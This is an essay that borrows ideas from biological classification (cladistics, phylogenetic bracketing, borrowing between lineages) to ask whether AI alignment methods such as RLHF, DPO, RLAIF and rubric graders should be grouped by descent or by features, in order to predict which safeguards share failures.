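Paul Griffiths, another philosopher who defended historical kinds in the 1990s, compared heredity to inertia. Organisms keep the form they inherited until something changes it, so we can expect relatives to stay alike even in traits nobody has studied.

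Alignment methods may still make a poor historical kind. Millikan accepts that generalisations about such kinds have exceptions (Manx cats have no tails), because copying is imperfect and environments change. She also thinks that few historical kinds can support a science, partly because people seldom know in advance which properties will hold across the kind. A zoologist knows from other species that the kidneys will be in much the same place in every frog, but alignment researchers have no comparable experience of which weaknesses usually survive when someone revises a method.

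### What relatives can predict

The cladist James Farris argued in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis* (1983) that groups based on descent summarise what biologists know about traits in the fewest words.

A classification by lineage can describe each group by the traits its members share. A trait common to the whole group needs only one entry, however many members there are, and each exception needs one more. The earlier example of the lizard, crocodile and bird illustrates this if we add the salamander as a more distant relative.

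| Trait | Animals that have it | Entries with crocodile beside bird | Entries with crocodile beside lizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold blood | salamander, lizard, crocodile | 2 | 2 |
| Four walking legs | salamander, lizard, crocodile | 2 | 2 |
| Teeth | salamander, lizard, crocodile | 2 | 2 |
| Scales over the whole body | lizard, crocodile | 2 | 1 |
| Four-chambered heart | crocodile, bird | 1 | 2 |
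| Gizzard | crocodile, bird | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 11 |

Recording cold blood takes two entries under either grouping, one for all four animals and one marking birds as the exception. Recording the heart takes one entry if crocodiles and birds are grouped together, as they are by descent, and two if they aren't, so grouping by descent needs one fewer entry in total.

Farris argued that a tree with fewer separate origins of traits also gives a shorter description, because entering a trait for a group corresponds to supposing that it arose once, in the group's common ancestor. He complained that nobody had derived clustering by raw similarity from the aim of describing traits efficiently, and that the published examples in favour of such clustering contained calculation errors.

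The result depends on which animals are in the table. Without the salamander, cold blood, legs and teeth would belong only to lizards and crocodiles, and a group for those two would need only one entry per trait. Grouping by descent would then take 10 entries and grouping by similarity 8. Descent does better once the comparison is wide enough to show which traits are old. A table that covered only RLHF and its closest relatives might therefore make lineage look less informative than it is.

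Applying Farris's argument to alignment methods raises a bigger difficulty. Biologists who use parsimony choose the tree to fit their data, but the history of alignment methods is partly on record, and the true history may not be the tree with the shortest description. If designers often borrow parts, the same part will appear on several branches and need an entry on each. How much information a lineage-based classification carries then depends on how closely methods resemble their ancestors, which researchers would have to measure.

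Biologists can use an extinct animal's relatives to predict traits that left little or no trace. Hearts hardly ever fossilise, so there is almost no direct evidence of what dinosaur hearts were like. But the crocodile line split off before dinosaurs appeared, and birds evolved from within the dinosaurs. Crocodiles and birds both have four-chambered hearts, and the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had one too. Dinosaurs descended from the same ancestor, so they probably also had four-chambered hearts. Someone who grouped dinosaurs with lizards because their skeletons looked similar would instead have predicted a three-chambered heart like a lizard's.

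The palaeontologist Lawrence Witmer set out rules for this kind of inference in 1995 and named it the extant phylogenetic bracket, because living relatives bracket the extinct animal on the family tree. The inference is strongest when both relatives have the trait. Crocodiles and birds both guard their nests, and in the 1990s palaeontologists described dinosaurs that had died sitting on their eggs, as the bracket predicts. When only one relative has the trait, the bracket doesn't show whether the extinct animal had it. Birds are warm-blooded and crocodiles are cold-blooded, so evidence about dinosaur metabolism has to come from other sources.

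A developer could reason in the same way about a line of three methods, each derived from the one before. Suppose the first and third fail when raters are tired, and nobody has tested the second. The developer can infer that the second probably fails too, without knowing why tired raters cause the problem. If the third fails but the first does not, the weakness may be new, so the developer would need to test the second.

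### Theories as lineages

Hull, the philosopher who described the schools of taxonomy as rival lineages of ideas, based that description on a general theory, which he presented at length in *Science as a Process* in 1988. In a summary published the same year, *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (Hull, 1988), he took the phrase "family resemblance" literally and argued that philosophers had misunderstood conceptual change because they had not treated systems of ideas as lineages related by descent.

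Hull wanted one account of selection that would cover both organisms and ideas. Its two main parts are replicators and interactors. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on copies of itself. An interactor, such as an organism, is something whose success or failure affects which copies spread. In science, the replicators are ideas and procedures, and the interactors are mostly scientists, along with their books and articles. Successive copies of an idea form a lineage.

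Biologists use descent to decide whether two animals belong to the same species, however alike the animals look. If theories work like species, descent should also decide whether two scientists hold the same theory, a consequence that Bradie (1991) called radical in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages*. Darwinians would then be people who learned from one another in the right way, and they would not need to share any core belief. Two scientists who reached identical views without any contact would not hold the same theory.

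Bradie liked classification by lineage as a way of doing history but doubted that lineage is what makes things the same. In one of his thought experiments, a stranger turns up in the Old West, marries, and has children. Nobody would say the stranger wasn't human just because he lacked the right ancestors. The same point applies to alignment methods in the earlier case of two teams that independently arrive at one training procedure.

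A defender of lineage can give up this part of Hull's theory with little damage to the case. Lineage can still help predict failures as long as shared descent usually makes methods alike, even if other things can make them alike too.

### Establishing descent between methods

Classifying methods by lineage requires a rule for deciding when one method descends from another. Two research groups published such rules in 2026. The rules cover science in general, not just alignment, and both groups were interested in helping AI systems generate research ideas.

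*Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) processed 1,030,314 AI papers from 1965 to 2025. It used a language model to give every citation one of seven labels, based on how the citing paper discussed the cited work.

| Label | What the newer work does with the cited method | Descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Extends | adds a new capability or component | yes |
| Improves | makes an existing component better and leaves the core alone | yes |
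| Replaces | swaps an essential component for a different kind of mechanism | yes |
| Adapts | moves the method to a new field, type of data or task | yes |
| Uses component | reuses the method as an auxiliary part | no |
| Compares | cites it only as a rival or baseline | no |
| Background | cites it for context or motivation | no |

For every label except "background", the model also had to quote passages describing the older method's problem, the new mechanism, and the trade-off. A program then deleted links whose quotations did not appear in the paper and links in which the supposedly older method came later. This left about 9.4 million links and 8,155 named methods.

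By these definitions, DPO descends from RLHF because the relation between them is "replaces". A system that only uses a finished reward model to filter its training data does not, because that relation is "uses a component". Wu and colleagues leave out such cases to separate inheriting a mechanism from borrowing a module. The rule is sensible for a history of ideas, but it leaves out too much for predicting shared failures, because a system that borrows a reward model also takes on its faults.

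Wu and colleagues checked the result against 30 influential survey articles. A language model extracted the lines of development that each survey described, and researchers audited its output. The graph contained 91.0% of the methods in the surveys. For 89.7% of the surveys' relations, it had a path from the older method to the newer one, and 92.0% of those paths had the right meaning. Together, the last two figures suggest that the graph captured about 83% of the relations correctly. But people who write surveys learn a field's history largely from its papers, so this test would miss any mistakes that the papers and the surveys share.

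*Ideas Have Genomes* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces what a later paper inherits from an earlier one by comparing their contents, rather than relying on citations alone. Its benchmark, IdeaGene-Bench, breaks each paper into small pieces such as the problem setting, the mechanism and the limitation being addressed. Annotators mark each piece of the earlier paper as inherited, changed or lost, and each new piece in the later paper as invented or imported. The most important comparison concerns the driver, which is the main mechanism. If the later paper did not inherit the driver, the two papers may only share a topic.

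Zhou and colleagues illustrate the test with systems that find objects in pictures. Faster R-CNN, from 2015, works in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that might contain an object, and another classifies each region. YOLO, from 2016, skips the proposals and predicts every box and label in a single pass over the image. YOLOv2 keeps the single pass and fixes weaknesses in YOLO by adding preset box shapes called anchor boxes, a step that stabilizes learning, and training on images of different sizes.

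YOLOv2 descends from YOLO because it inherited the single pass. Faster R-CNN and YOLO do the same task, but neither inherited the other's driver, so they count as competitors. A classification by topic would put all three together. But YOLOv2 also uses anchor boxes, an idea taken from Faster R-CNN, so a weakness in anchor boxes could affect both systems even though the test puts them in separate lineages.

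The full scheme has six relations, four of which are relevant here.

| Pair | Same task? | Driver | Descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO and YOLOv2 | yes | inherited, with repairs | yes |
| Transformer and Vision Transformer | no | inherited, moved from text to images | yes |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLO | yes | different | no |
| Faster R-CNN and DETR | yes | replaced | yes |

In both of the last two rows, the task stays the same and the driver changes, so they seem to describe the same situation. Yet Zhou and colleagues count DETR, a 2020 detector that uses a transformer to predict all objects at once, as a descendant of Faster R-CNN, while they count YOLO as a competitor. Their rule for unclear cases is to prefer descent "when lineage evidence exists", so something other than the driver must decide the classification, but they do not say exactly what.

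Unsurprisingly, people sometimes disagree about descent. Zhou and colleagues recruited 50 graduate students as annotators, who agreed on 84.7% of the relation labels before a third person settled the disputes. They disagreed on roughly one label in seven, although some of those disputes must have been about the type of descent rather than whether there was any.

The work was harder for AI systems. Zhou and colleagues wrote 1,029 questions about inheritance and gave them to 14 systems, publishing the results in July 2026. The best system, GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Claude Code, got 27.3% exactly right. The scoring was strict, with no credit for an answer that had the right parent but the wrong driver, and people also scored low. Still, on questions about checking a proposed lineage, the skill a developer would need most, the best score was only 17.4%. Newer models may do better.

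Some of the official answers are also open to argument. One sample question is to sort eight ideas about network design into two lineages. The official answer puts EfficientNet at the end of a line of hand-designed networks and MnasNet at the end of a line of networks found by automated search. But EfficientNet's base network also came from an automated search, over the same options as MnasNet's.

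### Objections to judging by ancestry

One objection is that a citation doesn't always indicate descent. Labelling each citation by type helps, but how much depends on the accuracy of the labels. The model that labelled the citations for Wu and colleagues was right 70.4% of the time, while a stronger model used for auditing was right 93.0% of the time. If errors were independent, all the labels in a chain of four links would be right only about 25% of the time with the first model, and 75% with the second. Descent is probably traced more reliably than that, because many of the errors confuse "extends" with "improves", and both count as descent.

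Other errors do matter. Wu and colleagues traced the ancestry of ConvNeXt V2, an image-recognition network, and recovered the four expected ancestors in the right order. But their search also listed Caffe as the earliest ancestor. Caffe is a software toolkit that the designers of the oldest network in the chain used to write their code. Including it is a mistake in a history of network design, though the link might be useful to a developer worried about shared bugs.

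The written record can also be wrong because authors misreport their influences. Hull's work otherwise supports the lineage view, but his own theory predicts this problem. Citing earlier work gives a scientist support but makes the new work look less original. Leaving out a famous predecessor gains nothing, because everyone who matters already knows whose idea it was, but leaving out a graduate student can make the work look more original with little loss of support. Hull thought that failure to give credit was the most common offence in science, much more common than publishing faulty results. If he was right, a family tree drawn from citations will favour famous ancestors. RLHF is among the most famous alignment methods, so such a tree may give it too many descendants.

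The best way to establish lineage is to look for evidence of copying in the methods themselves. Scholars who edit ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts were copied from which, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently. Similarly, two training methods with the same arbitrary constant or the same bug probably have a common source, regardless of what is written in their papers.

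Farris argued that shared details can be evidence of lineage even when many of them are misleading. Suppose methods A and B share ten unusual details, while B and C share one. Even if only one of the eleven likenesses is inherited, it is ten times as likely to be one that A and B share. The argument assumes that the details are independent, and Farris warned against counting linked traits twice, so ten details that arrived together in one software library are only one piece of evidence. Joseph Felsenstein had shown in 1978 that under some patterns of uneven change, collecting more traits makes parsimony more likely to produce the wrong tree. Farris dismissed Felsenstein's model as unrealistic for organisms, but alignment methods do change unevenly, so the warning is harder to dismiss for them.

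"Replaces" raises a more basic worry, because it is odd to say that a method inherited something it discarded. Bradie raised a similar problem for Hull. If a doctrine changes slightly each time one scientist passes it to another, the last scientist in the chain could believe the opposite of what the first believed. We could then infer little about what either believes from their membership in one tradition.

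Bradie's imaginary doctrine consists of a single claim, but a method has many parts, and replacing one leaves the others in place. A method does resemble its ancestor less with each revision. If every revision replaced a random fifth of a method's parts, 80% of the original would remain after one revision, about 51% after three, and about 11% after ten. A family tree is therefore most useful when it records how many revisions separate two methods and what each revision changed.

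Designers replace the parts they know cause trouble, rather than parts chosen at random. Known weaknesses should therefore disappear from a lineage faster than this calculation suggests, while unnoticed ones survive. This is probably the strongest point in favour of lineage, because a feature table leaves out the weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

Finally, a critic might say that classifying methods by lineage commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin instead of its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and this does not count against the structure. The critic would say it is just as unfair to call a method unsafe because its ancestor was unsafe.

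But a lineage-based classification can help developers decide which checks to run first, and a good result on a check should outweigh the method's lineage. A mechanic who has inspected a Valiant's ball joints and found them sound can ignore the model year. This reply works only if someone can run the check. For failures that appear only in systems more capable than today's, a developer may have little besides lineage to go on, and could reject a sound method because of its relatives without ever learning that it was sound.

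## The case for using both, given that methods borrow from one another

A developer can keep both a feature table and a family tree of alignment methods. Mayr and Bock wanted a single classification that takes account of both descent and later change. Pluralists would rather keep several classifications and choose among them according to the question.

### One classification from two criteria

Bock (1973) and Mayr (1974, 1981) defended the mixed system. They accepted the cladists' family trees but objected to basing a classification on the tree alone, because branches change at unequal rates, as birds and crocodiles did. They thought a taxonomist should work out the tree first, then move a branch out of its parent group if it has changed enough.

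DPO is a fair test of this for alignment methods. Its designers derived it from RLHF's training objective, so it clearly descends from RLHF, but it has also clearly changed from it.

| Part of standard RLHF | Kept in DPO? |
|---|---|
| Judges compare pairs of answers | yes |
| A formula links the judges' choices to scores for the answers | yes |
| A frozen copy of the model limits how far training moves it | yes |
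| A separate reward model learns the scores | no |
| The model writes new answers during training | no |
| Reinforcement learning raises the scores of those answers | no |

DPO kept three of the six parts. Mayr also cared whether a branch had taken up a new way of life, and DPO has a good claim to have done so. It trains on a fixed file of answer pairs, so a team with no reinforcement learning set-up can use it, and researchers have developed many variants of it. But its only information about what people want comes from the same sort of judgements that RLHF uses. One taxonomist could give DPO and its variants their own group, another could leave them where they were, and the mixed system has no rule that would show either to be wrong.

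Classifying DPO outside the reward-modelling group would make that group paraphyletic. Mayr would have accepted such a group, as he did for reptiles. The cladists' main reply was that readers of a mixed system can't tell which criterion produced a given group.

Suppose a mixed classification has three headings: reward-modelling methods, direct alignment algorithms, and representation engineering. Representation engineering has its own heading because it came from a different line of research, and direct alignment has one because it changed a lot after branching off from RLHF. The list doesn't show that these reasons differ. A developer who runs one safeguard from each group, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, might infer from the headings that the safeguards fail independently and calculate a 0.001 chance that all three fail. If the RLHF and DPO safeguards always fail together because they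 rely on the same judgements, the chance is 0.01.

Cladists also complained that no observation could show that a taxonomist had misjudged how much change justifies a separate group, whereas new evidence can overturn a claim about common ancestry. This is less of a problem for alignment methods, since a developer can sometimes check whether DPO fails when RLHF does. But a developer with those results can use them directly, and no longer needs to settle how much change justifies a separate group.

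Mayr's defenders could help readers a lot by publishing the family tree next to the classification, so that readers can see why each group exists. Readers would then use one diagram for descent and another for the amount of change, which is close to what pluralists recommend.

### Separate classifications for separate questions

Biologists classify cells, tissues and ecological communities as well as organisms, and nobody expects a classification of tissues to follow the family tree of animals. Even for whole animals, one grouping may not be enough. Crocodiles are cold-blooded like lizards but have a four-chambered heart like birds, so grouping them with only one of the two leads to a wrong prediction about either their heart or their blood.

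Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora (2012), in *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History*, found a similar split when they studied the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument from north-eastern Europe that resembles a zither. They compared 15 psalteries: two medieval ones dug up in Novgorod, Russia, and 13 later ones from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Russia. For each instrument they recorded physical features, such as whether it has a soundhole, and symbolic ones, such as a role in ritual. A program then linked each instrument to the one most similar to it.

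When the program used only physical features, it grouped the instruments mostly by their makers' language and linked the Latvian and Lithuanian ones to the Estonian ones. With only symbolic features, language mattered less, and the program linked the Latvian and Lithuanian instruments to the Slavic ones instead. Veloz and colleagues suggest that makers learned construction from a master who spoke their language, while symbols spread among neighbours as decoration. If so, each grouping is accurate for a different part of the instrument.

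Veloz and colleagues also tried combining the two, but the result depended on how they weighted them. With equal weights, the combined map looked much like the one for physical features alone, because the data included 80 physical features and only 20 symbolic ones. When they gave symbolism 75% of the weight, the two medieval instruments moved from the Latvian and Lithuanian group to the Finnic one (Estonian and Finnish). They find this link intriguing, because medieval Novgorod had many Finnic inhabitants, but no independent record of the instruments' ancestry exists to show which weighting is correct. A mixed classification of alignment methods would have the same problem. A feature table might have dozens of rows for what a method does and only one for its parent, so the parent would hardly affect the result.

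Using several classifications makes it easier for a developer to find one that makes two safeguards look unrelated. For example, a team that wants to count RLHF and DPO as two safeguards could classify methods by whether they train a separate reward model. A more cautious rule would treat two methods as related whenever any reasonable classification groups them together, but it would give no guidance about which to combine, because nearly every current method involves a large neural network and a broad enough category would include nearly all of them. It seems better to settle on the question, and the classification that suits it, before looking at which safeguards come out as independent.

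### Methods with several parents

Both versions of the middle view so far assume that a family tree is at least correct about descent. Borrowing makes that doubtful, because a method can borrow from several others, but a tree gives it only one parent.

The cornet, a small relative of the trumpet, is a good example. French makers first gave it valves in the 1820s. These early valves, known as Stölzel valves, send the air up or down through the middle of the piston. In the late 1830s François Périnet designed a valve in which the air passes across the piston. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell (the flared end) from the right of the valves to the left, which made the instrument easier to grip. Other makers copied this change, and some applied it to the old Stölzel models they still sold as a cheaper line.

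| | Bell on the right | Bell on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Stölzel valves | first French cornets | cheap models of the 1860s |
| Périnet valves | French cornets of the 1840s | Courtois's design |

No tree can explain these four cornets with only one change in each feature. If the valve changed only once, that change divides the tree into two parts, one for each valve. If the bell also moved only once, all the cornets in at least one part must have the bell on the same side. But both parts have cornets with the bell on the right and cornets with the bell on the left. So in any tree, one of the features must arise twice (or arise and then revert), even though the left-hand bell was invented only once and other makers copied it.

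Geneticists use the same four-way check to look for recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents. The check can show that something is wrong with the tree, but not the cause. *African harps as units of cultural evolution*, a cladistic study of another instrument, lists borrowing as one possible cause, along with independent invention, a return to an older form, similar materials or musical styles, and mistakes in recording the data. Alignment researchers can identify borrowing more easily than students of harps can, because a paper that borrows a loss function usually cites its source.

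Niles Eldredge, a palaeontologist who collects cornets, started with a tree diagram of the instruments but abandoned it. According to *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, his early diagram covered 36 cornets and 17 features and looked more like a bush, with bursts in which the same features appeared in many lineages. Eldredge attributed this to the way ideas pass between makers, and concluded that most algorithms for reconstructing biological history are unsuitable for artefacts.

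In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They computed one tree by overall similarity and another by parsimony, and ran a third analysis to suggest extra links between branches. They drew these links onto the similarity tree and deleted any that no feature in the parsimony trees supported. The blog post praises the move to a network but doubts that anyone else could repeat the procedure. The filter is also strange, because a single feature is enough to keep a link, and the trees that supply the feature assume there was no borrowing. The network is good evidence that cornets don't fit a tree, but weaker evidence about who copied whom.

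Some alignment methods have equally mixed ancestry. One is online AI feedback (OAIF), which Shangmin Guo and colleagues published in 2024. At each training step, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a second AI system picks the better one, and the model trains on that pair with a direct alignment loss such as DPO's. RLHF contributed the practice of judging the model's newly written answers, RLAIF the AI judge, and DPO the loss.

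```
              RLHF
            /  |   \
           /   |    \
       RLAIF   |    DPO
           \   |    /
            \  |   /
              OAIF
```

DPO had dropped fresh answers, and OAIF borrowed them back from the older line of methods. A tree has to place OAIF under either DPO or RLAIF, which makes it look only distantly related to the other. A developer who finds it under DPO might not think to check it for the weaknesses of AI judges, and one who finds it under RLAIF might forget to check the loss.

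The diagram also suggests giving each part of a method its own family tree. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar idea for human cultures, taken from Robert Boyd and colleagues. A culture could be a tightly integrated whole that people inherit together, an inherited core with borrowed additions, several bundles that each have their own history, or a loose collection of customs from many sources. If it consists of bundles, a tree may work for each one, provided someone can tell where one bundle ends and the next begins. OAIF looks like a set of bundles, and they are unusually easy to separate because engineers designed the loss and the judge as replaceable parts.

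A part can have a different lineage from the whole even when nothing has been borrowed. Humans and chimpanzees are each other's closest living relatives, but Evans and colleagues report that about 30% of the human genome supports a different tree, in which either humans or chimpanzees are closest to gorillas. This happens when an ancestral population carries several versions of a gene and its descendants keep different ones.

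### How much borrowing a tree can stand

Borrowing might still be too rare to matter much, or trees might remain accurate despite it. Anthropologists have argued for years about whether cultures mostly branch, with each group modifying what it inherited, or mostly blend with their neighbours. *Testing for Divergent Transmission Histories among Cultural Characters*, a study of Iranian tribal textiles, calls branching phylogenesis and blending ethnogenesis.

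In 2006, Mark Collard, Stephen Shennan and Jamshid Tehrani fitted trees to a collection of cultural data sets and a collection of biological ones. The trees fitted both about equally well on average, which is surprising if culture is mostly blending. But this doesn't show that borrowing is equally common in both. Convergence also makes data fit a tree badly, so the two collections could fit equally badly for different reasons, and customs that groups borrow as a package can still fit a tree well. Some of the relationships that trees suggest among Turkmen and Iranian weaving traditions also contradict the tribes' written and oral histories.

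A simulation can test the problem more directly, because whoever runs it knows the true tree. In *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* (2009), Greenhill and colleagues simulated language traits evolving along two known trees, with languages borrowing from one another at rates from zero to half of all traits every 1,000 years. They then reconstructed the trees with Bayesian methods, which estimate how probable each possible tree is. The reconstructed trees stayed close to the true ones even when languages borrowed around 15% of their traits every 1,000 years. The estimated dates of the splits were somewhat less accurate and tended to be too recent.

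Results in the same simulations were worse when the tree was lopsided, when its branches were short, and when a few branches did most of the borrowing. Alignment methods probably meet all three conditions. DPO has many variants while other methods have few, new versions can appear within months, and a few popular methods supply many of the borrowed parts. So the result for languages is less reassuring for alignment methods than it first looks.

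An alignment researcher can often get the tree from published papers, though, without reconstructing it from features. The harder problem is using the tree to infer something else, such as which traits go together or which ancestor had a given trait. Charles Nunn and colleagues simulated this kind of inference and concluded that researchers should use it only when they are almost certain that traits pass from parent to descendant. Thomas Currie and colleagues replied that the simulated borrowing rates were unrealistically high, and that the tree-based methods did no worse than linear regression, which ignores ancestry. Evans and colleagues side with neither, and advise caution wherever people expect a lot of borrowing.

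Currie's reply helps the case for using lineage at all, because it suggests that a developer loses little by consulting an imperfect tree. But "no worse than ignoring ancestry" is a low standard for deciding whether two safeguards are independent.

*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* notes that grain farming, statehood and writing are widespread among speakers of Indo-European languages, partly because groups inherited them and partly because groups borrowed them later. A family tree that leaves out borrowing tends to place the origin of such traits too early, in an ancestor that never had them. The researchers therefore used historical knowledge to limit which traits the ancestors of the largest language groups could have had, and reran their analysis.

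The same error could spoil the inference from relatives that biologists use for dinosaur hearts. That inference works because crocodiles couldn't have borrowed their hearts from birds. In the earlier example of three methods in a line, the first and third fail when raters are tired. The third method's designers may have copied the faulty part directly from the first, in which case the second may be fine. Dated papers and code would show whether they did, so the developer can correct the tree much as the historians of statehood did.

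Things can also become alike by developing near one another. Evans and colleagues discuss a family tree of football codes in which Canadian football is closest to American football, although Canadian football derives from rugby union. Similarly, two alignment methods from the same laboratory could resemble each other because they share code and raters, even if their papers build on different earlier methods.

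### Two trees over the same methods

*Explainable Innovation Engine* (Meng, 2026) presents a system that keeps two classifications of the same methods, one by descent and one by similarity. The system covers research methods in general and is meant to help a language model propose new ones.

A language model first reads documents and identifies the methods in them and the earlier methods that contributed to each. The links form what Meng calls a provenance tree. For the similarity tree, the system turns each method's name, summary and keywords into a list of numbers and clusters methods whose numbers are close. It then groups the clusters into larger ones, and a language model summarizes each. When answering a question, the system uses the two trees for different jobs, as a pluralist would want. It works down the similarity tree to find relevant methods, then back along the provenance tree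 to find their ancestors.

The provenance "tree" starts as a network, since Meng accepts that methods usually have several parents. The language model rates each parent's contribution from 1 to 5, and the system converts a rating r into a weight of (r − 1)/4. For example, ratings of 5, 4 and 2 become weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and dividing each by their total gives shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The parent with the largest weight becomes the primary parent. The search for ancestors follows only primary parents, multiplying the weights at each step, and stops when the product falls below a threshold.

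Suppose the model gave those shares to OAIF's parents, with 0.5 for DPO, 0.4 for RLAIF and 0.1 for RLHF. The search would go from OAIF to DPO and then to RLHF. It would skip OAIF's direct links to RLAIF and RLHF, which together carry 0.5 of the recorded contributions, as much as the link to DPO. Skipping the direct link to RLHF does no harm because the search still reaches RLHF through DPO, but skipping RLAIF leaves out the source of OAIF's AI judge.

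A small change in the ratings could also change the primary parent. If the model had rated RLAIF 5 and DPO 4, the search would have gone through RLAIF and missed DPO. The primary line also covers a smaller share of the contributions with each generation. If every method in the chain had parents with the same three shares, the primary line would account for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the contributions after three steps.

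The engine keeps the other links as "supporting edges", which it can use to explain and score a new method, so a person inspecting OAIF could still see its link to RLAIF. But the weights measure how much a parent contributed to an idea, and a parent with a weight of 0.1 can still be the source of the flaw.

Meng tested the engine on 600 questions in six subjects. Thirty experts compared its answers with those of the same language models in plain chat, without knowing which was which. The engine scored higher in every subject, with the largest gain in mathematics and the smallest in sociology. Plain chat also lacked the engine's other components, so we can learn little about the two trees from this comparison. In a more useful follow-up test, Meng switched off only the search for ancestors. Scores fell, most of all in mathematics, so ancestry seems to have added something that similarity alone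 missed. Meng did not try removing the similarity tree or following secondary parents, and the scores measured answer quality rather than success at predicting failures.

A developer who wanted to predict failures could instead follow every link. But with three parents per method, there are up to 27 lines of descent after three steps, and Meng chose a single primary parent partly to keep searches fast. Labelling each link with the part it passed on would reduce the number to follow. Someone worried about AI judges would then follow only the links marked "judge", from OAIF to RLAIF, and could stop there because the judges in RLHF were people.

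## What later methods inherit from reward modelling

Labelling each link in a family tree of methods with what it passed on requires knowing what every new method kept, changed and dropped. Reward modelling is a good lineage to try this on because its designers mostly named their starting points and published their formulas. Later methods can inherit its assumptions, working parts or data. Trained models can also inherit weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and a model's weights often have a different ancestry from the method that trained it.

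### From video clips to rubrics

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as it can, which is difficult when nobody can write a formula for the reward. In the early 2010s several groups tried to infer the reward from people's choices. Riad Akrour and colleagues asked which of two complete runs was better, and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had picked. Aaron Wilson and colleagues asked about short segments of runs, but their answers came from a simulation rather than from people.

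In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues followed Akrour's general approach and adopted Wilson's way of asking questions. They replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network and had people compare video clips one or two seconds long. Because the clips were short, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group using less than ten times as much human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

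From 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarisation and later for following instructions of all kinds. This step drew on both reward modelling and a separate line of work. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that other groups were already training language models by reinforcement learning for other purposes. Developers also began building the reward model from a copy of the language model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, so the reward model started with everything the language model had learned.

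RLAIF replaced the human judge in 2022 but still depended on human feedback, because the AI judge had already been trained on it. For attributes such as harmlessness, the only further human input was written principles.

Much of the research from 2026 uses an AI judge to score answers during training, without first fitting a reward model to comparisons. The judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for the given prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each criterion has a weight, the judge marks it as met or not met, and software combines the marks into a score between 0 and 1. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and an answer meets the first and last, a simple weighted average would give it 4/6, or 0.67.

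| Step | Kept | Changed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | people's choices between two examples of behaviour, and a reward inferred from them | a neural network learns the reward, and people compare short clips | hand-picked features |
| Summarisation, 2019–2020 | comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning | text replaces clips, the reward model starts from a language model, and a penalty limits drift | separate rewards for each moment of behaviour |
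| Instruction-following, 2022 | the whole pipeline | prompts cover whatever users ask | the restriction to one task |
| RLAIF, 2022 | reward model, reinforcement learning, penalty | an AI judge compares answers using written principles | some or all human comparisons |
| DPO, 2023 | comparisons, the formula linking them to scores, the penalty | the language model learns straight from the pairs | separate reward model, reinforcement learning |
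| AI judge as reward | one score per answer, reinforcement learning | a language model scores each answer directly | fitting a reward model to pairs |
| Rubric grader | AI judge, one final score, reinforcement learning | the judge checks a list of weighted criteria | the judge's single overall impression |

The ancestry of the last row is disputed. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, include the original RLAIF method among the early steps towards rubrics. But they also describe how researchers in evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety arrived at explicit criteria independently. Rubric graders therefore descend partly from RLAIF and arose partly through convergence.

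Rubrics also draw on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer to a maths or coding problem against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents rubrics as a way to extend this training to tasks with no single right answer. Training with verifiable rewards shares the reinforcement learning step with RLHF but uses no preference judgements.

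The table is too short to include some smaller features that later methods dropped. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. They also averaged several reward networks, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons. The standard formulas for RLHF and DPO include neither precaution.

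Averaging has since returned, now applied to AI judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different AI judges and found that the choice of judge alone changed its scores substantially. A plain average of the judges did no better than the best single judge, but an average that gave confident judges more weight and skipped answers on which the judges disagreed did better than any single judge.

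### How DPO does without a reward model

Reward models and DPO rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score r and predicts choices from the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time. Chess ratings work in much the same way. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until the predictions match the judges' recorded choices as closely as possible.

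RLHF then trains the language model to score well without drifting too far from where it started. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

where both averages run over answers that the model in training writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much that costs.

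This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β × average of log[ π(y) / π\*(y) ].

The first term does not depend on the model in training. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the ideal model is π\*, the frozen copy with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring answers. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

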